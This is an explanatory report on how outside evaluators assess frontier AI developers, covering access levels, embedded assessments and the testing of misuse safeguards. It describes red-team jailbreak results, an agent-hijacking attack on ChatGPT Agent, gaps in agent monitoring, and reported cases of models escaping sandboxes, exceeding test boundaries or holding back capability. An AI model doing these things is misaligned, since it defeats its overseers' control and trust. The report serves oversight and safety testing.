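The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules could list what staff may share and name someone who can quickly decide doubtful cases. They should also protect anyone who follows them in good faith, even if a manager later regrets the disclosure. Private interviews would help too, if managers don't learn who said what. However, these measures would give the developer less control over its secrets, and the evaluator may find it harder to check an anonymous account.

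The Forum's conditions call for candid conversations with the developer's staff, but their protections against retaliation apply to evaluators and don't mention the employees who talk to them. Anyone who uses the conditions as a contract template should extend the protections to those employees.

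## What evaluators need to see, and how access is arranged

An evaluator can test a claim only against evidence they can see. Testing whether a biology graduate can get past a chatbot's filter takes little more than an ordinary paid account. But to find out whether a monitor reads every agent session in the company, an evaluator needs the company's logs, because querying the model can't provide that evidence. The client and the developer should agree on access after they write the claim and before the work starts. An evaluator who learns in the second week that the evidence is in a system they can't access may have to report on a narrower question than the one the client asked.

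Asking for everything is no solution, because each extra permission takes staff time to arrange and gives secrets another way to leak.

### From the public product to the inside of the model

Access to only the released product is enough to show that a jailbreak works, but it's a poor way to measure what the model could do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the product's guardrails hide the model's full ability, and that limits on the number of requests may keep the evaluator from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. Any danger the evaluator finds is also in a product that customers can already use.

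Giving evaluators access before release, usually through an API, solves the timing problem. Evaluators can measure what each safeguard contributes by testing versions with some safeguards switched off. In the invented virology chatbot example, the helpful-only model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the public version let 4 correct answers through. Suppose the developer also supplies a version with refusal training but no filters, and it lets 30 through. Refusal training then stops 50 correct answers, and the filters stop another 26. If scientists complain about the filters and the developer wants to loosen them, it knows that doing so could let through up to about 26 more correct answers per 100 questions.

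A helpful-only model can still score misleadingly low if the evaluator prompts it badly or the model holds back. Reading the chain of thought helps to distinguish these cases from real inability. A model that works out the right answer in its reasoning and then gives a wrong one is more capable than its score indicates. The evaluator still can't rule out reasoning that the model never writes down. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought, written answers to a questionnaire, and a guide to setting up Codex, the software in which OpenAI's coding agents run. The guide is useful because an agent in badly configured software fails at tasks it could otherwise do.

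All of this is black-box access, in which evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. If a model picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks 50 times has a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing that answer. With grey-box access, the evaluator can read the 2% directly from the log-probabilities. Developers have a reason to keep these numbers private, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

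White-box access covers the whole model. The evaluator can inspect its activations (the signals inside the network as it processes a prompt), compute gradients (which show how small changes would shift its output) and fine-tune it. A little fine-tuning can show whether knowledge the developer tried to delete comes back, which prompting alone might never reveal. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors cite research in which access to a model's internal state made red-teaming more effective than black-box queries alone. But nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably from its activations, and even a complete understanding of the model wouldn't show whether the monitor was switched on.

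### Records, documents and staff

Evaluators need evidence from inside the company to check claims about how a developer trains and uses its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Earlier checkpoints and training records can show when a behaviour began and whether the reward encouraged it. Monitoring data can show which sessions a monitor covered, what it flagged and what staff did next. The data can't show sessions that nobody logged, so an evaluator looking for gaps needs a second source for comparison, such as records of the computing time agents used.

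Documents and staff help an evaluator interpret those records. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report using existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR the private version and extensive non-public data. A reader with only the public version could have criticised Anthropic's reasoning, but would have had much less basis for concluding, as METR did, that July's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

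Employees can tell evaluators which documents are out of date and which alerts everyone ignores, but they can also misremember or repeat what their managers believe. So an interview is most useful when it leads to something the evaluator can check.

Even very deep access may not produce a clear answer. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, both METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about what the evidence showed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Even if Anthropic closed that gap completely, evaluators would still not know what the company itself hasn't worked out.

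### Three access levels for the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. The Code allows this to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but doesn't specify what any of them involves. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that they believe correspond to those phrases.

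| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

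The information includes details of the training data, the planned deployment, and the developer's test results and mitigations. An evaluator who has it can look for gaps in the developer's tests instead of unknowingly repeating them.

The levels give developers and evaluators a shorthand for negotiating access. However, they are the researchers' interpretation and don't bind the European Commission. A developer could offer AL1 for a much more capable model and point out that even this level corresponds to "best practice". The evaluator's best reply is to cite the last column of the table, but using that column requires someone to judge that a new model poses low risk before choosing the access. If the developer makes that judgement, it may rest on the same capability tests that the evaluator should be checking.

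Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A client who wants the monitoring of internal agents tested should ask separately for the live monitor and its logs, since even unlimited access to the model wouldn't provide them.

### Time and computing budget

Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. In the same January paper, the time outside evaluators get ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

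A short test limits what a clean result can mean. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent escapes from a sandbox. Each attempt takes eight hours and costs $150 in computing, and the developer's limits allow four attempts at once, so the evaluator completes 12 a day. (The numbers are invented.)

| Time | Attempts | Computing cost | Escape rate that a clean result rules out, at 95% confidence |
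|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 36 | $5,400 | About 8% |
| 25 days | 300 | $45,000 | About 1% |

Even an escape rate of 2% would be disastrous if thousands of agents will run in that sandbox, and a three-day test would miss it about half the time. The evaluator could shorten the test by running more attempts in parallel, if the developer raises the limits and somebody pays. But people would still need time to invent new attacks, repair faulty tests and read the results. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which was too little time to read the records of the Hugging Face incident themselves, and access to more records would have given them even more to read.

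Extra weeks also mean more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay a release. Keeping the tested version available afterwards would help and takes little effort. Another team could then repeat a surprising result on the same model, even if the developer has replaced it for public users.

### What embedded assessments add

A remote evaluator has to ask for things by name, which is hard when she doesn't know what exists. Suppose she notices that a monitor produced no alerts for six hours. She has to send a written question and wait for an answer, which may cover only what she asked. If she worked in the building, she could ask the engineer who runs the monitor, learn that somebody had moved a batch of agents to another cluster, and ask to see that cluster's logs the same afternoon.

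In the GovAI-led paper from September 2026, Charnock and colleagues list this flexibility as one of five benefits of embedded assessments. The others are stronger physical security for sensitive systems, a view of risks that depend on the company's internal practices, the chance to fix weaknesses before they cause an incident, and a faster response after one. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing.

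There is still little direct evidence from AI companies. METR's March exercise at Anthropic supports the claim about finding weaknesses early. The claim about faster response is mostly a prediction, though a plausible one. The investigators at OpenAI in the summer could neither query the model involved nor get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. An evaluator with a standing agreement might have been able to do both on the first day.

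Developers worry that an embedded assessor might come across misconduct unrelated to the assignment, though they may be reluctant to say so. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such findings, including what happens if a court or regulator demands them. Without such an agreement, a company's lawyers have a reason to keep assessors away from anything the lawyers haven't reviewed.

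### Designing an embedded assessment

In their GovAI-led paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments start with three areas of internal AI use: agent monitoring, the security controls and permissions that restrict agents, and model alignment. All three are central to the risk, feasible to assess now and hard to examine from outside. A limited scope helps a small team finish, but anything beyond it goes unexamined. The protection of model weights, for example, is outside these areas, and Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover it later.

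Information can come from infrastructure (such as sandboxes and training environments), people or documents. Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators see whatever employees doing similar work can see. Evaluators could also request anything else, and the developer would have to supply it or give a specific reason for refusing. If evaluators had to justify every request instead, they would struggle to explain why they needed a record without knowing what was in it.

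An assessment of fixed length is easy to budget for, but evaluators can't follow up on something they discover on the last day, and a reluctant company can stall until the time runs out. An assessment of flexible length lets evaluators pursue leads. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, because models and safeguards change quickly and fixes need to be tested. They accept periodic reviews of flexible length as an interim step. Under continuous assessment, evaluators who work closely with the same engineers for years may find it harder to criticise them, so it makes sense to rotate the evaluators.

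Timing affects what an evaluator is likely to find. A developer that picks the date can choose a week when everything is in order. Periodic visits remove that choice but still give staff time to prepare. Visits can also follow an incident or a major change to a system, and Charnock and colleagues recommend targeted investigations in those cases. Unannounced checks, like the surprise visits to factories in Gujarat, are the best way to learn what happens on an ordinary day. An evaluator could open the monitoring dashboard on a Sunday night and check whether it showed the agents then running, but only if the evaluator already had an account and a building pass.

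The written terms should cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence and legal protections. Evaluators have the most leverage to negotiate these terms before the company announces the partnership, because withdrawing afterwards over a refused request would embarrass both sides.

### How developers protect their secrets

An evaluator who can study a filter closely may learn exactly how to get past it, and their notes would help attackers if leaked. Someone who works at several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues collect precautions against these risks, many from other industries, in their January paper on access levels.

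Least privilege, a basic security principle, means giving each person only the permissions their task requires. An evaluator testing an agent monitor might be able to plant test sessions and read the resulting alerts, but not copy the model's weights, and their account would expire when the contract ends. These restrictions limit evaluators' freedom to follow unexpected leads. A quick process for requesting and approving new permissions reduces this problem, though it also gives the developer a chance to refuse.

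Developers can also log which evaluators connect and which files they open. These logs also protect evaluators, since someone wrongly suspected of a leak can show that they never opened the file. Lending evaluators company laptops keeps sensitive material on machines that the developer can configure and later wipe. But logs from these laptops may also reveal what an evaluator is searching for, or even a draft of their criticism. The contract should therefore let only security staff see the logs, not the team whose work is under review.

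A developer can provide a supervised reading room for its most sensitive documents, and screen and escort visitors. An escort is reasonable while evaluators read documents but a poor idea during interviews, because an employee may not want to criticise a safeguard in front of a colleague.

Software can provide some of the protection. An interface can let evaluators run certain grey-box and white-box tests without giving them the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, could let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Enclaves currently require everyone to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

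### Evaluators as targets

METR disclosed two security incidents on 31 August 2026. In the more serious one, attackers stole an API key, a code that gives access to an account, and used METR's credits to run AI models for three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* puts the commercial value of this usage at about $600,000. METR lost no money because the AI developer had supplied the credits for free. In the other incident, in May, attackers probed METR's public infrastructure. METR found no evidence that attackers reached sensitive information in either incident.

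According to The Stack, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March and accidentally exposed the key through an app that AI had written from loose instructions. A flaw in the app let people in when it should have shut them out. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so no bill or spending limit alerted anyone. Its staff were also used to strange error messages from large evaluations and early models, and didn't take these as a warning.

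The key belonged to METR's account for generally available models, which limited the damage. If the same mistake had exposed a key to an unreleased helpful-only model, the thief would have had access to a model that no customer can buy. Evaluators may be easier to attack than the developers whose models they test, and one that works with several developers is a particularly attractive target. The remedies are relatively simple. A spending limit helps even when the credits are free, and keys can be set to expire quickly and work only from approved machines. The developer that supplied the credits could also have watched for unusual use.

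Evaluators also have to contain the models they test. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. If evaluators worked on the developer's equipment, they wouldn't expose a key on a personal server, but this wouldn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's models escaped from its own sandbox in July.

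### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. The terms include internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face.

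OpenAI's four pilots, announced in November, are narrower. Transluce has published its terms, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's descriptions of the others. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the quoted descriptions.

| Evaluator and host | People | Length | Models, systems and records | Staff | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing, as Anthropic's chief executive pledged | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
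| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, with related training data, test results and monitoring records | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | – | – | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | – | The first phase covers one training run |
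| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff whom OpenAI approves | 6 weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Not among the published terms | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | – | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings | Aims to help OpenAI improve safety more than to inform the public |

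Goodfire's assignment differs from the rest because its specialists study what happens inside a model, and OpenAI's researchers will use most of what they find. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could still make the models safer, but by the Frontier Model Forum's distinction, it is closer to giving the developer expertise than to an independent check.

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the METR team at Anthropic has a broad assignment while each of OpenAI's assessors has a specific one. METR's work at OpenAI may also grow, since METR and OpenAI had preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

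### The dispute over "employee-level" access

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work.

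The missing messages may be a bigger loss than they seem. Before the Hugging Face incident, an assessor who could search them might have connected the agents' message board, which one OpenAI team saw in May, with the outage that agents caused in July. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have met that team. Searching Slack could also expose personal conversations and secrets unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could avoid much of that problem by limiting the search to channels about the systems under assessment.

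Apollo has described what it may be unable to determine. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If, for example, an engineer on the list mentions that a faulty reward ran for a week during training, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, which may be in records it can't open. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

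Apollo Research considers the right to explain these conditions an essential part of the agreement. Such an explanation lets readers tell whether an evaluation found no problem or left the question unanswered. It won't answer the question for them, and Apollo might not know enough about the records it never saw to say what was missing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, each assessor gets what their evaluation needs.

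Those are good reasons for a cautious pilot. Matching access to the question is sensible, and formal confirmation can keep a misunderstood remark out of a public report. But those reasons don't make the access employee-level, and Transluce says that its own is not. An employee can talk to a colleague without the company first approving the conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which no law requires OpenAI to host, and considers the assessors credible, but he concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. The lack of an industry standard is also a weaker excuse after October, because Anthropic gave METR broader access without one. In early December, it was not yet clear whether that arrangement produces better findings or more leaks.

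Access is only one factor in which company's assessors learn more. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests also matter. A small expert team with the right logs could easily find more than a larger team with broader access.

Transluce's pilot should provide some evidence on whether OpenAI is willing to go further. Transluce's staff can request more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

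## Testing safeguards against misuse

A test of misuse safeguards has six steps. The evaluator first defines the help that the model must not give, then measures what the model could provide without safeguards. Next, the evaluator tests the safeguards separately and together, and records how much skill and time it takes to defeat them. The last two steps are to check whether the answers obtained are useful and to time the developer's response. Later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, an evaluator who never tested the unprotected model can't tell whether an attack produced the model's best answers or much worse ones.

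### Defining the prohibited help

Misuse is hard to define in cybersecurity because security staff ask for much of the same help as criminals. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic sorted the requests these classifiers handle into four categories.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
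| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, which paid security testers also do | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the fairly harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but gets in the way of more legitimate work. An evaluator needs the margin's boundaries in writing before testing starts.

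The evaluator then needs a set of test requests. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, specialists in the threat write requests that represent the main paths to harm. If there are too many paths to cover, they can choose tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless work. Someone who can't get help with those tasks probably can't get help with the rest. This assumption needs checking because safeguards can have odd gaps. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak while refusing others in the same category.

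### Measuring what the unprotected model can do

Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much safeguards can restrict a model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model, completed 95% of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its safeguards completed 1.5%. The safeguards may not account for the whole gap, since GPT-5.6-Cyber is also better at writing exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards would better isolate their effect. According to ExecutiveGov, developers frequently give the US institute CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed new agreements with developers in 2026.

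A high score doesn't show that the model makes an attack more likely, because the same answers may be in a textbook. To measure uplift, the evaluator has to compare people who have the model with people who don't. UK AISI did this with non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. Because odds differ from probabilities, this would mean a success rate of about 34% with the model if the rate with only the internet were 10%. Someone with a feasible protocol would also still have much more work to do to recover the virus.

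Standard methods for evaluating uplift are only now emerging. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISSI (formerly CAISI), is taking public comments on draft practices until 22 February 2027.

### Testing each safeguard alone, then all together

Testing safeguards one at a time shows which ones are effective. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the recall of its monitoring system, the share of dangerous cases the system flags. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. An evaluator would want to know whether the other safeguards catch the roughly one in five dangerous cybersecurity cases that the system missed.

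The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that refusal training lets through 10% of attacks and a monitor misses 20%. If their failures are unrelated, 2% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the refusal training also gets past the monitor, 10% get through, the same as without the monitor. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. Evaluators can find out how well this works only by testing the whole system.

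Flaws that look harmless alone can also be dangerous together. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents, which would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own statement.

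Some safeguards are easier to test separately. If a developer keeps banning its red-teamers, they spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for flaws. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when the system would have banned them, letting them continue, and adding a time penalty for each ban. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to try. For example, a tester who gets through after 10 hours and three would-be bans, at 8 hours a ban, has a score of 34 hours.

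### Recording skill and time

Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each tester, showing the number of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The shape of the curve matters as much as the total. One tester might get one answer every two hours. Another might get nothing for 20 hours, then find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests, and collect all 50 answers in the next hour. An evaluation that stopped after 20 hours would record ten answers for the first tester and none for the second, and would miss the universal jailbreak, which is the worse problem.

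The record should also include what the testers knew. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and told it immediately what the classifiers had flagged. A real attacker has none of this information and would probably need longer to find the same flaws. Giving testers this access is the right choice for finding as many flaws as possible, but the hours they take aren't comparable with those from a test through the public product.

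Hours also leave out how bad the flaw is. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The first score covers expertise in hacking and the third covers expertise in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Severity also depends on the date. A jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects that flaw.

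### Checking that the answers are useful

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still produce poor answers, because the tricks that defeat a filter may also impair the model. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with and without the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in an early round and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, though that last result applies only to this jailbreak.

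Biology is harder to grade because evaluators should not grow a dangerous virus to test whether instructions work. UK AISI scores laboratory protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. It checked the scoring by having a selection of protocols tried in a laboratory.

### Timing the response

Even good safeguards will sometimes fail, so the evaluator should also measure how quickly the developer notices and reacts. The evaluator should time how long it takes to get from the first harmful request to an alert, from the alert to action against the account, and from the discovery of a jailbreak to a working fix. An evaluator could arrange a drill with the developer's managers, use a jailbreak from an ordinary account without warning the monitoring staff, and time the response.

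OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. That is fast, but it measures only the time from report to fix, and a criminal who found the flaws wouldn't have reported them.

How quickly a developer must respond when safeguards fail depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to bring the risk back down. When they simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards, using example figures, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack. They leave faster threats as an open question. Cyberattacks are one such threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra developed a working exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours, so a repair the next day could come too late.

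The evaluator should then attack the repaired safeguard with variations on the original jailbreak, since the developer may have blocked only the exact version it received. OpenAI did this for Astra with old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. OpenAI also searched for entirely new methods and found more jailbreaks, which it then addressed.

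### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to defeat the safeguards. Whoever decides whether to release the model still needs to know how many real attackers would give up before then, and how much harm the rest would do. Clymer and colleagues address this with their uplift model, which estimates how much risk releasing an AI model adds. They apply it to novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and count only attempts that last more than two weeks.

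The calculation uses four estimates:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts in a year;
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend on an attempt;
- *p*(*t*), the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*.

The annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries, given how long each of them persists. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the AI model and once for the model with its safeguards. The difference is the uplift. (In the published paper, the formula for the world without AI contains the success curve for the unprotected model, which appears to be a misprint.)

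The red team's results change *p*(*t*). Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes two useful requests a day and has a 5% chance of success after 60 requests, or 30 days. The red-teaming suggests that getting 60 requests past the safeguards would take another 45 days. With the safeguarded model, the novice then has the same 5% chance, but only after 75 days. In general, if *Q* is the number of requests a day and *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards,

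*p*(safeguarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*

The risk falls because fewer people will persist for 75 days than for 30.

A simplified example leaves out the time curves. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Without it, 2% would succeed, and with unrestricted help, 6% would. Some of them persist until they get past the safeguards and receive the full benefit. The others give up on the model and have the same 2% chance as before. (All the numbers are invented.)

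| Situation | Successes among those with the model's help | Successes among the others | Total | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No safeguards | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 10% persist past the safeguards | 6 | 18 | 24 | 4 |
| 30% persist past the safeguards | 18 | 14 | 32 | 12 |

If the developer had decided in advance to accept no more than 10 extra successes, it could release the model in the third case but not the fourth. The safeguards stop most people in both cases, so saying that they "stop most misuse" wouldn't help the developer decide.

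The example assumes that persistent people are no more capable than anyone else, which is probably wrong. Suppose the 10% who persist would succeed 5% of the time unaided and 20% with help, while the averages for the whole group stay the same. They would then account for 15 extra successes instead of 4, and the developer shouldn't release the model. The share who persist is also hard to estimate, since few people would answer a survey about it honestly.

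The full model has similar weaknesses. It assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed, although a well-publicised jailbreak might encourage more people to try. It also assumes that novices would make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them. However, an overly cautious model that keeps predicting disasters will burden developers unnecessarily and lose credibility. The method also doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests, because safeguards can add little effort to them.

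Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one possible route among several. The model's main advantage may be that it makes the guesses explicit. In the simplified example, anyone who disagrees with the release decision can see that the disagreement is about who persists, and can ask the developer for evidence on that.

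### What a clean result proves

Sometimes every attack fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is then the value at which *n* independent attempts would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 clean attempts, the figure given earlier, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero.

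A bound of 1% can still allow a lot of harm. If people send a service a million dangerous requests in a year, up to 10,000 could get past the safeguard. A single attacker who makes 300 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, some of OpenAI's tests of Astra give an automated attacker a budget of attempts and pass the model only if it withholds unsafe help on every attempt.

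The 3/*n* rule holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If a team makes 300 attempts that are all variations on ten ideas, and the variations of each idea succeed or fail together, it has effectively made only ten attempts. The bound is then roughly 3/10, or 30% (26% by the exact formula). Attackers who learn from their failures are a bigger problem, because their first 300 attempts put no limit on the chance that the 301st succeeds. Once an attack works, other people can copy it.

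A clean test record guarantees little, as Claude Fable 5 shows. According to XOOMAR, Anthropic said that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Soon after the model launched in June 2026, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to it. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says the government reportedly did so because of warnings that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, and access returned the next day.

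The bounty found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, but someone got past the safeguards within days of that result. The result may still have been accurate, since a jailbreak can be worrying without being universal. When skilled people attack a safeguard and fail, the evaluator should report who they were, how long they spent, what access they had and what they were looking for, rather than a percentage, which would suggest more precision than the test has.

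When testers find no way past a safeguard, the result is more convincing if the group of attackers was larger and more varied. Public competitions are one way to recruit such a group. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on one in which participants attacked AI agents.

### What the British and American institutes have found

UK AISI has published the most useful series of results on deployed safeguards. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and had timed how long its experts took to find them. The jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

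| Reported | System | Type of misuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Two leading systems released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes for the earlier system, more than 7 hours for the later one |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | One jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT at the time | Cyber | About 6 hours to get hacking tips |
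| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours |

The first row is the best evidence that safeguards can improve. A jailbreak that was already public worked on the earlier system. On the later one, an expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took about 40 times as long, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems, which may come from different developers, so the comparison shows that better protection was possible but not that any one company improved that much in six months.

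Protection was also very uneven. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Biology may be easier to defend because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusal training, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

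More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

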